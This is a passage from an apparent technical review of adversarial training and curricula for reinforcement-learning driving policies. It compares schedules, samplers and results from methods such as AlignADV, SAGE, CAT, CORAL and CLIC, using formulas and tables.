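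Srinivasan and colleagues do not specify whether the third step continues training the policy from the first step or starts afresh. They write that this step trains "an ego-agent", which suggests a fresh start. In that case, the final policy never had an easy phase, and the first step only gave the attacker a competent opponent. That can still be useful, since a frozen generator trained against a beginner helped little in the ADV-0 experiments. If the third step continues from the first policy, the pipeline is a curriculum with one abrupt change.

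Srinivasan and colleagues compared the two policies in 100 simulations on a three-lane highway with hostile drivers. The policy from the third step earned more reward and lasted longer on average than the policy from the first, though they show this only in graphs, without exact numbers. The two measures largely overlap, because a car can earn up to 0.8 points per step for driving fast in the right-hand lane and loses only 1 point for a crash, so most of the reward comes from surviving.

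The test also favours the third-step policy, because the attacker was trained to beat the first policy and the third-step policy was trained against that same attacker. The test gives some evidence that training against an attacker helps against that attacker, but no evidence about the order of training, because the only comparison is with a policy trained without one.

### AlignADV's ramp

AlignADV, the method that Mei and colleagues developed, has no separate stages. Each episode starts from a scene in a library, and a random draw decides whether the generator adds a new attack to it. At step $t$ of a run of $T$ steps, the chance of a new attack is

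$$P_t=1-\max\left(\rho_{\min},\;1-\kappa\,\frac{t}{T}\,(1-\rho_{\min})\right)$$

The constant $\rho_{\min}$ is the share of episodes that never receive a new attack, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly the ramp rises. With the values that Mei and colleagues chose, $\rho_{\min}=0.1$ and $\kappa=2$, the formula simplifies to

$$P_t=\min\left(0.9,\;1.8\,\frac{t}{T}\right)$$

The chance is zero at the start, 18% after 100,000 of the million steps, and 90% from the halfway point. If $\kappa$ were doubled to 4, the chance would reach 90% a quarter of the way through.

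The policy meets more attacks than the formula gives, because AlignADV stores its attacks and can reuse them. It keeps up to five for each of its 382 training scenes. If an episode lasts 80 steps, then after 100,000 steps the policy has driven 1,250 episodes and met about 110 new attacks, which make up 23% of the recorded scenes and stored attacks combined. If the method picks at random from that pool, an episode at that point has an 18% chance of a new attack and a 19% chance of a stored one, or 37% in all.

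By the halfway point, most scenes would have their full five stored attacks, and about 98% of episodes would be hostile. AlignADV selects scenes more often when it predicts that the policy will fail in them, which probably raises both shares further. Ordinary traffic may therefore almost disappear from the second half of training, even though the formula leaves one episode in ten without a new attack.

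Mei and colleagues compared several generators and several ways of choosing scenes, but they kept the ramp the same or left it unspecified. They also did not say whether the CAT runs in their comparison used the ramp. The savings in training steps they reported for AlignADV are therefore not evidence that the ramp helps.

### SAGE: more attacks and stronger ones

Nie and colleagues train policies against their generator, SAGE, and gradually increase both the share of episodes that contain an attack and the aggressiveness of the attacks. They argue that frequent, aggressive attacks can destabilise a policy that has just begun to learn. They also want to keep the policy from forgetting how to drive in ordinary traffic.

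After each episode, a random draw decides whether the next one will contain an attack. The chance starts at 10% and ends at 90%, but the paper gives two versions of the increase. In the printed formula, the chance rises linearly over the whole run, reaching 50% at the halfway point. According to the accompanying text, it reaches 90% by then. The table shows both versions next to AlignADV's ramp. The values for the second version assume a linear rise up to the halfway point.

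| Share of training completed | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignADV, chance of a new attack | 0% | 18% | 45% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SAGE, chance of an attack by the formula | 10% | 18% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| SAGE, chance of an attack by the text | 10% | 26% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SAGE, adversarial weight | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

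Averaged over the run, attacks occur in 50% of episodes according to the formula and 70% according to the text. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which version the researchers ran.

The adversarial weight $w$ in the last row controls the intensity. A higher weight goes with a more hostile mixture of SAGE's two fine-tuned generators. The weight also determines how SAGE ranks the paths that the mixture proposes:

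$$\text{score}=w\,R_{\text{adv}}-(1-w)\,P_{\text{real}}$$

$$R_{\text{adv}}=\begin{cases}10\,(1-k/H) & \text{if the path hits the ego vehicle at step } k \text{ of } H\\ e^{-0.2d} & \text{if it misses by } d \text{ metres}\end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the smallest distance between the two cars' centres, and $P_{\text{real}}$ is a penalty for implausible motion. For example, one candidate might be a violent swerve that hits the ego vehicle halfway through the scene, with $R_{\text{adv}}=5$ and a penalty of 8. Another might pass five metres away, with $R_{\text{adv}}=0.37$ and a penalty of 2. At a weight of 0.5, the swerve scores −1.5 and the near miss −0.8, so SAGE picks the near miss. At a weight of 1.0, the penalty no longer counts and the swerve scores much higher, so SAGE picks the swerve.

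In this example, the choice switches at a weight of about 0.56. If the weight rises linearly, the switch happens roughly an eighth of the way through training, so the gentle phase can be much shorter than the full ramp.

The early attacks are mild on average. Against a policy already trained in log replay, attacks at a weight of 0.5 caused a collision in 14% of scenes, barely more than the 11% at SAGE's most realistic setting. Attacks at a weight of 1.0 caused one in 28%. Multiplied by the frequency of attacks, these rates imply that such a policy would crash in an attacked scene in about 1% of all episodes at the start of the schedule and 26% at the end. SAGE's training therefore begins with something close to a non-reactive start, although it has no separate non-reactive phase.

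### SAGE against training in log replay

Nie and colleagues used 300 recorded scenes for training and 70 for testing. They trained one policy with SAGE and its two ramps and another only in log replay, then tested both against SAGE's attacks at full strength and in ordinary recorded traffic. In the last row, a failure is a crash or a departure from the road.

| Measure | SAGE's attacks, trained with SAGE | SAGE's attacks, trained in log replay | Ordinary traffic, trained with SAGE | Ordinary traffic, trained in log replay |
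|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision | 31% | 44% | 16% | 23% |
| Route completion | 69% | 62% | 77% | 72% |
| Failures per episode | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

In both tests, the policy trained with SAGE collided less and drove further than the one trained with log replay. The difference is clearer under attack than in ordinary traffic, where the collision rates differ by seven percentage points and the reported spreads are five points for SAGE and two for log replay.

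Total failures fell much less than collisions did. Under attack, collisions fell by 13 per 100 episodes but total failures by only 7. If each episode ends at its first failure, subtracting collisions from total failures leaves about 30 other failures per 100 episodes for the SAGE policy and 24 for the log-replay policy. In ordinary traffic, the figures are 32 and 27. The SAGE policy therefore seems to have traded some collisions for more departures from the road, as did the CAT-trained policies that Stoler and colleagues tested.

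Nie and colleagues credit the two ramps for the good results in ordinary traffic. Their comparison can't show this, because the policy trained in log replay was trained without either SAGE's attacks or the schedule. The attacks alone could have produced the whole improvement, and a policy trained against them at full strength from the first episode might have done as well or better.

Their ablations don't resolve the question either, because none of them changes when the policy meets the attacks. They remove the penalties for implausible motion and for breaking the limits of the map, replace the fine-tuning method, vary the reward difference required for a training pair, and compare SAGE with generators trained for one fixed setting. These changes all affect how SAGE generates attacks.

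A more informative test would keep SAGE's generator and switch off one ramp at a time. One run could hold the attack frequency at its average and let the intensity rise, and another could do the reverse. Holding the frequency at 90% from the start would be a less clean test, because it would increase the total number of attacks as well as introduce them earlier.

### CAT without a documented ramp

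The original CAT experiments come closest to adversarial training without an easy start. In Zhang and colleagues' published algorithm, every episode includes a hostile path. The policy starts from scratch, and the listed settings include no ramp for frequency or intensity. It is unresolved whether the released training script, cat_RLtrain.py, adds a ramp that the paper leaves out.

If the code matches the paper, CAT shows that a policy can learn from attacks in every episode. The table compares that policy's crash rate and route completion with those of three others. "Attacks made once" refers to hostile paths that Zhang and colleagues generated before training to target the recorded human's drive.

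| Training traffic | CAT's attacks, crashes | CAT's attacks, completion | Log replay, crashes | Log replay, completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 43% | 63% | 20% | 73% |
| Rule-based attacks | 30% | 57% | 16% | 62% |
| Attacks made once | 37% | 63% | 17% | 69% |
| CAT | 28% | 68% | 13% | 72% |

Compared with log replay, training against CAT cut crashes by 15 percentage points under attack and by 6 in ordinary traffic. The corresponding figures for SAGE with its two ramps were 13 and 7. The two experiments used different test scenes and attacks, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. But they show that an improvement of this size doesn't depend on a documented ramp.

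Nie and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they trained a policy against CAT themselves. It collided in 18% of episodes in ordinary traffic, compared with 23% for log replay, but completed only 67% of the route, compared with 72%. Against SAGE's attacks it collided in 37% of episodes, six percentage points more than the policy trained with SAGE. This difference may not be due to the ramps, because the two policies trained against different generators and Nie and colleagues don't specify whether the CAT runs followed the same frequency schedule.

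Comparisons with CAT therefore mean different things in different papers. In the ADV-0 experiments, CAT had the same ramp as the methods it was compared with, so those results don't show whether a ramp helps. In the experiments with SAGE and AlignADV, CAT may or may not have used a ramp. Even a baseline known to have no ramp would isolate the effect of the schedule only if it used the same generator as the method with the ramp.

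### CORAL: an ablation of the schedule itself

In *CORAL*, Saleem and Kim (2026) tested a fixed schedule separately from the rest of their method, but the schedule did not involve adversaries. They trained a policy with PPO in CARLA to drive to a destination, follow a planned route and obey traffic lights. The streets contained no other vehicles or pedestrians, so the policy could collide only with fixed objects.

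Training runs for 500,000 steps and moves to a new stage after 60,000, 150,000, 250,000 and 350,000. The routes are 10 to 20 metres long in the first stage and 100 to 150 metres in the last. The limits on mistakes also tighten. In the second stage an episode ends after the car has spent 2.25 seconds on the pavement, and in the last stage after 0.7 seconds. Saleem and Kim chose fixed step counts to keep the schedule identical across runs, but acknowledge that it can't adapt to how quickly the policy learns.

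A second schedule changes the reward. It raises the weight on following the route from 0.2 to 1.0 and the weight on obeying traffic rules from 0 to 1.0, while lowering the weight on making progress from 1.0 to 0.75. The policy can therefore learn to reach a nearby destination before it has to follow the route closely and obey traffic rules.

Saleem and Kim trained four policies, one for each on/off combination of the two schedules. When a schedule was off, training used its final-stage settings from the first step. They then tested every policy on the same 100 long routes. The table gives the share of routes on which the car reached its destination.

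| | Routes lengthen in stages | Full-length routes throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Reward changes in stages | 99% | 90% |
| Final reward throughout | 72% | 55% |

Lengthening the routes in stages added 9 percentage points with the changing reward and 17 with the fixed one. Changing the reward in stages added 27 points when the routes were also lengthened in stages and 35 when they were not. Route completion differed less, at 96% with the full schedule and 87% with no schedule. The policy trained without a schedule usually covered most of the route but often failed to finish it.

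Extra practice on the final task can't explain the advantage of the full schedule. The policy trained with that schedule drove full-length routes under the final rules for only its last 150,000 steps, whereas the policy trained without a schedule did so for all 500,000. Both trained for the same number of steps, but the scheduled policy attempted more episodes because short routes take fewer steps. Some of the benefit of shorter routes may come from those extra attempts.

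Each result comes from a single training run, so chance could account for part of the differences. In another experiment in the paper, Saleem and Kim trained policies with the full schedule and four versions of the laser sensor input, including one with no laser input, and all four policies reached between 96% and 100% of their destinations. Runs with the full schedule thus seem to vary little. Runs without it could vary more, but a drop to 55% is large.

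The results also don't show whether the schedule improved the final policy or only sped up learning. Saleem and Kim note that they can't show the policy without a schedule had stopped improving when training ended at 500,000 steps. It might have caught up with another million steps.

CORAL supports the argument that an easy start gives the policy a learning signal, since a policy that can barely steer may still reach a destination 10 metres away by luck. Its first stage also teaches little that the policy must later unlearn, because driving towards the destination remains right throughout. Moving from harmless traffic to attackers differs in this respect, because a gap that was safe in log replay may become dangerous.

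### The missing comparison

The direct test of a non-reactive start would be to train policies against the same adversary for the same total number of steps, some with a first phase in log replay and some without. Srinivasan, Mei, Nie, Zhang and their colleagues all omit this comparison. Other papers may include it, but the results for these four methods cannot replace it.

The test would not take especially long. If crash rates varied between runs by about three percentage points, as they did in the ADV-0 paper, about 17 runs on each side would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three points. At CAT's speed of four hours per million steps, 34 runs of a million steps each would take less than six days. With only five runs on each side, the number of seeds in some of the ADV-0 experiments, the difference would have to be about six points for the test to have the same chance of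 detecting it.

Testing the policies throughout training would show whether the easy start helps them reach a given crash rate sooner. To learn whether it also lowers the final crash rate, the researchers would have to keep every run going until it stopped improving, even if that took more than a million steps.

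## Curricula that follow the policy's progress

An adaptive curriculum, unlike a fixed schedule, chooses the next scenes based on how well the policy currently drives. It needs an estimate of how the policy would do in each scene and a rule for choosing scenes from those estimates. The estimates can be out of date by the time training uses them, and a rule that favors difficult scenes can keep choosing ones that teach the policy nothing.

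### Predicting crashes from test drives

*Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (Niu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) described an early method of this kind, called CLIC. It uses a library of 65,494 short attacks on a straight three-lane highway, in which one to four hostile cars tried to hit an earlier driving policy. The simulator replays the hostile cars' motion unchanged, so they are fixed-path adversaries.

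CLIC trains the policy in ten rounds. At the start of each round, the current policy drives through 4,096 randomly chosen attacks, and the simulator records which drives end in an accident. A small neural network learns to predict these outcomes from the starting positions and the hostile cars' motion, then estimates the chance of an accident for every attack in the library. CLIC draws 128 attacks with probabilities proportional to these estimates, and the policy trains ten times on each.

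In a separate check, the network correctly predicted the outcome of 88% of unseen attacks, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 62%. The choice of attacks also shifted toward a weakness the researchers introduced. When they made a trained policy less aware of cars ahead on its left, the share of chosen attacks with a car there rose from 17% to 28%.

The table gives the share of the whole library that policies drove through without an accident, averaged over five seeds.

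| How training chose its attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No training | 62.0% ± 4.0 |
| At random | 75.4% ± 2.7 |
| Only attacks the policy had just failed | 77.5% ± 2.5 |
| Fixed stages, adding more hostile cars | 76.2% ± 1.9 |
| Fixed stages, ordered by difficulty before training | 73.0% ± 2.3 |
| CLIC | 79.8% ± 1.7 |

CLIC's policies handled 62% of the attacks that had defeated the untrained policy, compared with 56% for random sampling. They also forgot slightly less, still passing 90% of the attacks that the untrained policy had survived, compared with 87% for random sampling. Training in stages ordered by difficulty did worse than random sampling, perhaps because a ranking based on an untrained policy soon stopped matching what was hard for the policy as it trained.

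CLIC's lead of 4.4 points over random sampling is not much larger than the effect of changing one training setting. Raising the policy's exploration parameter from 0.10 to 0.15 cut CLIC's success rate to 76.5%, and raising it to 0.20 gave 78.8%. Niu and colleagues chose 0.10 by experiment, which could have favoured CLIC if they didn't tune the other methods as carefully. They also tested every policy on the library it had trained on, so the results don't show how the policies would handle new attacks.

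A count of training steps leaves out the test drives CLIC uses for its measurements. Each round has 4,096 test drives and only 1,280 training drives. Training still took more than 83% of the running time here, but the test drives could add substantial time in a slower simulator.

### The hardest scenes or the middling ones

CLIC and AlignADV both give each scene a weight of $1-p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of success. The main alternative is $p(1-p)$, the size of the learning signal in the toy model described earlier, which is largest for scenes that the policy gets through half the time. The table compares the two rules, and its shares assume a library with equal numbers of scenes at each level.

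| Predicted success | Weight $1-p$ | Share of draws | Weight $p(1-p)$ | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 63% | 0.0475 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 0.25 | 72% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 3% | 0.0475 | 14% |

The $1-p$ rule gives the most weight to scenes where the policy has the most left to gain, even though it rarely succeeds in them. The $p(1-p)$ rule gives the same weight to a scene the policy nearly always fails and one it has almost mastered.

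The rules differ most for a scene that no driver could survive. Its success probability is zero, so $p(1-p)$ gives it no weight, while $1-p$ gives it the maximum weight. As the policy improves, $1-p$ lowers the weights of solvable scenes but keeps this scene at the maximum.

Suppose that 40 scenes in a library of 1,000 are unsolvable. Under the $1-p$ rule, they make up about 8% of draws when the policy succeeds in half of the other scenes, and 29% when it succeeds in 90% of them. With only one unsolvable scene, the share at that 90% success rate would be about 1%. Favouring the hardest cases is therefore safe only after the unsolvable ones have been removed. AlignADV's generator is fine-tuned to avoid them, but CLIC has no such filter, so some of its later training may have gone to unsolvable attacks.

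An experiment with simulated robots in *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) supports this reasoning. The robots learned to reach a goal among obstacles and were tested on the layouts they handled worst. When every training layout was solvable, choosing layouts by $1-p$ worked about as well as choosing them by $p(1-p)$. When training could include unsolvable layouts, the $1-p$ rule performed poorly because it favoured them.

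The $p(1-p)$ rule has a weakness when $p$ comes from a predictor. If the traffic replays exactly and the policy is deterministic, each scene has only one possible outcome, so its true success probability is either zero or one. A prediction of 0.5 then reflects only the predictor's uncertainty. The rule would favour the scenes whose predictions are least certain, which may not be the ones the policy is about to master.

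Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, tested the $p(1-p)$ rule on driving with up to 80,000 recorded Waymo scenes. They used self-play and measured $p$ directly as the share of cars in a scene that reached their goals. With all 80,000 scenes, policies trained with the rule reached a 99% success rate, and training was 72% more sample-efficient than with random sampling. A simple rule that favoured crowded scenes did equally well at that size but gave no advantage in smaller sets.

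These gains are in training speed, since the researchers measured how soon each method reached a 99% success rate. That rate doesn't measure safety well, because a car could collide, carry on and still count as a success. A stricter version counts only cars that arrive without colliding or leaving the road.

Measuring success by the share of cars that succeed also tilts the choice toward scenes with few cars. When one car fails, $p$ is 0.5 and the weight is 0.25 in a scene with two cars, while $p$ is 0.95 and the weight is 0.0475 in a scene with 20. Koprulu and colleagues observed a shift toward scenes with few cars as training progressed.

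### Learning potential

A curriculum can also use the critic's errors to judge what a policy is ready for. Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* for a policy that uses camera images to drive through CARLA junctions without traffic lights. The other vehicles are ordinary traffic and get no reward for causing a crash.

A random generator creates scenes by choosing a junction, the ego vehicle's start and destination, and the number, type and goals of the other road users. An editor makes small changes to existing scenes, such as adding a car, removing an obstacle or moving the destination. The method keeps up to 1,000 scenes in a buffer. In 80% of cycles, the policy trains on 32 scenes from the buffer, and the editor then makes two changes to each. In the other 20%, the generator proposes new scenes. A new or edited scene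 enters the buffer only if its learning potential exceeds the lowest in the buffer.

The researchers estimate learning potential with a measure called positive value loss:

$$U=\frac{\max(0,A_1)+\dots+\max(0,A_T)}{T},\qquad A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

$$\delta_k=r_k+\gamma V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $V$ is the critic's estimate of the return from a state, and $\delta_k$ is how much better step $k$ turned out than the critic predicted. $A_t$ adds up these differences from step $t$ onwards, and $T$ is the number of steps. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the constant $\lambda$, set to 0.9, reduces the influence of later differences. The maximum discards negative values, so the score measures how far a drive exceeded the critic's predictions.

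Suppose a scene's outcome depends on one decision, with 60 points for success and 5 for a crash. If the critic correctly predicts the average score, the mean positive surprise at success rate $p$ is $55\,p(1-p)$, which is 13.75 points at $p = 0.5$ and 2.6 points at 0.05 or 0.95. With an accurate critic, learning potential is therefore highest for scenes of middling difficulty, as the researchers intend.

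An inaccurate critic breaks this link. If it predicts 40 points in a scene where the policy always earns 60, the score is 20, so a mastered scene outranks every scene whose value the critic estimates accurately. Rutherford and colleagues found this problem in their robot experiments, where positive value loss correlated only weakly with $p(1-p)$ and many solved layouts scored as highly as the useful ones.

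Positive value loss can also miss scenes worth practising. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes it as a highly biased estimate of how much a policy could improve, because it depends on what the current policy achieves. If a policy crashes every time in a scene, the scene scores low once the critic predicts the crash, even if a simple manoeuvre would have avoided it. In experiments by Koprulu and colleagues, positive value loss underperformed with 1,000 scenes and improved with larger sets.

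Abouelazm and colleagues compared their curriculum with training on randomly generated scenes, testing both policies at junctions that neither had seen. The table gives success rates during training at two traffic levels, 75% and 100% of the maximum number of road users and obstacles.

| Policy updates | 75% traffic, random scenes | 75% traffic, curriculum | Full traffic, random scenes | Full traffic, curriculum |
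|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 million | 25% | 58% | 12% | 50% |
| 1.25 million | 14% | 57% | 4% | 37% |
| 1.50 million | 39% | 65% | 29% | 51% |
| 1.75 million | 43% | 66% | 38% | 51% |
| 2.00 million | 55% | 68% | 35% | 56% |

After one million updates, the curriculum policy did better than the random-scene policy did at any point up to two million. This is strong evidence of faster learning if the results hold across seeds, but the researchers don't give the number of runs. The success rates also vary a lot; in full traffic, for example, the curriculum policy's rate fell from 50% to 37% before recovering.

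The evidence for a better final policy is weaker. In 75% traffic, the random-scene policy gained 12 points in the last quarter of a million updates, so it had probably not finished learning. The curriculum's lead there had shrunk from 33 points to 13. In light traffic, with half the maximum number of vehicles, the final success rates were 80% and 71%. A third policy, trained on a fixed set of scenes, reached 45%.

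The curriculum also gave its policy more practice in crowded scenes, because the number of road users in its training scenes rose over time and eventually exceeded the number in the random ones. That alone could explain much of the 21-point lead in full traffic. A random generator set to produce denser traffic would have been a useful comparison.

### A teacher with a difficulty setting

*Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Ratz et al., 2025) adapts how the other cars behave but keeps their starting positions random. A teacher policy controls the surrounding traffic at CARLA junctions and reacts throughout the episode. A difficulty setting $u$ determines whether the teacher helps or hinders the driving policy, called the student.

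Each car under the teacher's control receives the reward

$$R_{\text{car}}=(1-K)\max(0.1,\;1-|u|)\,R_{\text{own}}+K\,u\,R_{\text{ego}},\qquad K=\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{50}\right)$$

Here $R_{\text{own}}$ rewards the car for its own driving, $R_{\text{ego}}$ is the ego vehicle's reward, and $d$ is the distance between the two vehicles. The setting takes nine values from 1 to −1. At 1, nearby cars benefit when the ego vehicle does well, so they clear its path. At 0, they are rewarded only for their own driving, and at −1, they benefit from hindering the ego vehicle.

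If distances are in metres, $K$ is 0.61 at five metres and 0.01 at 15, so distant cars have little incentive to interfere. At the most hostile setting, a car five metres away loses 0.61 points for every point the ego vehicle earns and gains only 0.04 for each point of its own driving reward. Its reward therefore gives it little incentive to avoid a crash and does not require it to leave the ego vehicle a way to escape.

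The teacher and student take turns training, so neither faces an opponent that changes within its own training phase. The teacher trains for ten iterations on randomly chosen difficulty settings, and then the student trains for ten. The student's next iteration is harder if it succeeds in more than 75% of an iteration's episodes, and easier if it succeeds in fewer than 25%. The student also has a 30% chance of practising an easier level, to limit forgetting.

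A given setting may not be as difficult after the teacher has trained. An optional recalibration phase tests the student at every level, over 100 episodes, and uses the results to choose where the student's next training phase starts. The table gives success rates at unseen junctions for students trained with and without this phase.

| Difficulty setting | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
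|---|---|---|
| 1 (helpful) | 59% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 57% |
| 0 (self-interested) | 40% | 45% |
| −0.5 | 44% | 39% |
| −1 (hostile) | 45% | 40% |

Without recalibration, the student did slightly better in hostile traffic than in self-interested traffic, so the levels were not in order of difficulty. With recalibration, success fell fairly steadily until it levelled off at the two hardest settings. But recalibration helped at the easier levels and hurt at the harder ones, so it didn't produce a more robust student overall. The two teachers probably differed as well, since each had trained alongside its own student.

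Even the student with recalibration succeeded in only 65% of episodes at the easiest setting, below the 75% needed to move up. Its success rate may have been higher at the junctions where it trained, or recalibration could have started it at a harder level. If neither was the case, it would seldom have met hostile traffic.

The researchers compared this student with one trained only among CARLA's rule-based cars. Each cell below gives the success rate, the crash rate and the average speed in metres per second.

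| Test traffic | Trained with the curriculum | Trained among rule-based cars |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 72% / 21% / 2.2 | 76% / 3% / 1.4 |
| Teacher, helpful | 65% / 31% / 1.8 | 43% / 38% / 0.8 |
| Teacher, self-interested | 45% / 53% / 1.7 | 47% / 53% / 0.9 |
| Teacher, hostile | 40% / 58% / 1.6 | 41% / 59% / 0.8 |

In hostile traffic, the two students crashed almost equally often, although only one had trained with the teacher. The curriculum student drove about twice as fast and got slightly further along its route. The researchers value this assertiveness because the other student tended to wait until the junction was empty, and ran out of time in 18% of its episodes among rule-based cars. They also describe the curriculum student as safer among rule-based cars, but it crashed seven times as often there as the other student. The experiment shows that training can adjust reactive traffic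 to a student's progress, but it does not show that this makes the student more robust to attack.

### Predicting success from the policy's actions

AlignADV estimates the policy's chance of success without running new test drives. Mei and colleagues selected 149 probe states, some from typical driving situations and others from moments just before a likely collision. They present each state to the current policy and record the steering and acceleration it outputs. They call the resulting 298 numbers a behavioural fingerprint.

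The fingerprint describes the policy in general, so the predictor also needs information about each scene. It takes 20 moments from an earlier policy's drive through that scene, including the start and the moments closest to a collision, and computes the action the current policy would take in each. Each action then gets six value estimates, two from the policy's own critics and four from the critics of two expert policies trained in advance. A neural network combines all this into a predicted probability of success.

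Mei and colleagues train the predictor before the main run, using drives by policies saved at different stages of learning, and then freeze it. During the main run, they use it to update the predictions for the whole library every 25,000 steps.

Given one scene where the policy succeeded and one where it failed, the predictor ranks them correctly 78.6% of the time, compared with 67.4% for a cautious value estimate used alone. Of the tenth of scenes that the predictor ranks as most likely to end in failure, 88.5% do. The predictions are useful, although many scenes near the middle of the ranking will be ranked wrongly.

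The fingerprint contributes very little to this result. Without it, the predictor still ranks 78.1% of pairs correctly, and 87.4% of its most confident failure predictions are right. One likely reason is that the fingerprint is the same for every scene at a given point in training, so it can't rank one scene above another by itself. It is much better at measuring overall ability. A model using only the fingerprint predicted a policy's average success across many scenes with a typical error of 2.2 percentage points. Such estimates could help decide when to make training harder, but AlignADV increases its attacks on a fixed schedule.

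The predictor should have an advantage over a record of past results, which soon goes out of date. The library can hold about 2,300 scenes and stored attacks. If episodes last 80 steps, a million steps contain 12,500 episodes, or about five per entry in a full library, so a past result could be almost 200,000 steps old. The predictor also uses situations from an old drive, but it checks how the current policy would act in them.

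### Four samplers with the same generator

Mei and colleagues compared four ways of choosing scenes while keeping AlignADV's generator the same. The first sampler chose at random, the second used a static measure of each scene's complexity and risk, the third used the policy's past results in each scene, and the fourth used the predictor. The last two columns give the number of training steps needed to bring the crash rate below 16% in ordinary traffic and below 36% under attack.

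| Sampler | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Crashes under attack | Steps to target, ordinary | Steps to target, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.8% ± 2.6 | 33.3% ± 1.3 | 693,000 | 895,000 |
| Static difficulty | 14.7% ± 2.3 | 35.5% ± 4.4 | 876,000 | 950,000 |
| Past results | 14.9% ± 1.1 | 35.0% ± 1.9 | 913,000 | 785,000 |
| Predicted success | 11.8% ± 1.8 | 31.4% ± 3.5 | 564,000 | 656,000 |

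With the predictor, the policy reached the crash target in 19% fewer steps than with random sampling in ordinary traffic, and 27% fewer under attack. These figures isolate the predictor's contribution much better than the 40.6% saving that Mei and colleagues emphasise, which compares the full method with CAT. Two-thirds of that saving comes from changing the generator and the other third from adding the predictor. Under attack, the full method saves 31%, about four-fifths of it from the predictor.

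The predictor's advantage nearly disappears when the target is route completion. Training with the predictor reached 75% completion in ordinary traffic after 583,000 steps, compared with 601,000 for random sampling. Almost all the reported step counts differ by multiples of about 18,400, which suggests that the researchers tested the policies at that interval. If so, the lead on route completion is a single testing interval. The counts also exclude training the expert policies and collecting drives for the predictor.

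How quickly a policy reaches a crash target depends partly on its final performance. Three of the samplers finished with crash rates close to 15% in ordinary traffic, just below the 16% target. A policy that levels off so near the target may cross it early or late by chance. The predictor's policy finished at 11.8%, so it would probably have crossed 16% sooner even if it had taken just as long to level off. A higher target, such as 25%, would better measure early learning speed.

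The evidence for greater robustness under attack is weak. With the predictor, the average crash rate is 1.9 points lower than with random sampling, a difference of about two of the 98 test scenes. The range within one standard deviation of the predictor average, 27.9% to 34.9%, contains the whole corresponding range for random sampling, 31.9% to 34.6%.

Mei and colleagues used several seeds but don't say how many. With five seeds per sampler, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.7 points, so a 1.9-point gap could easily be due to chance. Detecting a true difference of that size 80% of the time would take about 30 seeds per sampler.

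The result in ordinary traffic is more convincing. The predictor's lead over random sampling is three points, with a standard error of about 1.4 if there were five seeds. The predictor did clearly better than all three alternatives, which finished within 0.2 points of one another. It is a little surprising that a sampler meant to target a policy's weaknesses helps most clearly in traffic without attacks.

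A curriculum does not always beat random sampling. The static and history-based samplers both took longer than random sampling to reach the crash target in ordinary traffic, and both had higher average crash rates under attack. CLIC's fixed difficulty stages also did worse than random sampling, so a static ranking seems a poor guide to what to train on as the policy changes.

Training speed and final robustness need separate measurements because they can rank samplers differently. Under attack, sampling by past results reached the 36% target 110,000 steps before random sampling but finished with a crash rate 1.7 points higher. The difference in final crash rates is within the variation between seeds, so the trade-off may not be real.

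The comparison suggests that current predictions are more useful than old results. It doesn't test whether favouring the hardest scenes is the best way to use those predictions, because none of the four samplers combined the predictor with $p(1-p)$.

The predictor also has less control over training than the comparison suggests. After it picks a scene, AlignADV's ramp often adds a new attack, and from halfway through training it does so in nine out of ten episodes. The predictor has made no estimate for that attack, so its prediction helps only if a scene that was hard before the attack is still hard, but solvable, after it.

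## Over-caution, forgetting and overfitting to one adversary

Training against attacks can leave a policy with new faults. It may hang back from every car in case one is hostile, drive worse in ordinary traffic than before, or learn to escape only one kind of attack.

### When slowing down pays

The reward in the CAT experiments gives a policy good reason to be timid. It pays for distance, so a car that drives slowly still collects the same points per metre, only later. With a discount of 0.99 per step and ten steps per second, a one-second delay multiplies the value of everything still to come by $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90. A crash forfeits all of it. If a one-second delay would avoid the hostile car, slowing down pays whenever the chance $p$ of a crash at full speed satisfies

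$$p>1-0.99^{10}\approx 0.10$$

That chance depends on how many training episodes contain an attack and how often the attacks succeed. In tests by Nie and colleagues, rule-based attacks hit a trained policy in 66% of scenes and CAT's attacks hit it in 30%. A policy that can't tell a hostile car from a harmless one until it is too late should slow down for both once rule-based attacks appear in about 15% of episodes, or CAT's in about 32%. The published CAT algorithm puts an attack in every episode, so caution is the right response during training and becomes a fault only where attacks are rare.

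Rule-based attacks especially encourage braking. The rule-based generator built by Zhang and colleagues puts the hostile car in the ego vehicle's path, so the ego vehicle can avoid it simply by arriving later. Nie and colleagues also ran these attacks against a rule-based driver that is given every car's position, predicts collisions and slows down to avoid them. The attacks hit this driver in only 24% of scenes. The generator tailors each attack to the driver under test, so the trained policy did not face exactly the same attacks. Still, the gap between 66% and 24% suggests that a car can avoid most rule-based attacks by braking early, and a policy trained on them would learn to do so.

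### The cost of caution in three experiments

Three experiments trained policies in log replay, against rule-based attacks, and against CAT, then tested them in ordinary recorded traffic. Each cell gives route completion, then crash rate. Two of the experiments used the learning algorithm TD3, and the ADV-0 experiments used six algorithms, including TD3.

| Experiment | Log replay | Rule-based attacks | CAT |
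|---|---|---|---|
| CAT's original comparison | 73% / 20% | 62% / 16% | 72% / 13% |
| SAGE's rerun | 72% / 23% | 63% / 13% | 67% / 18% |
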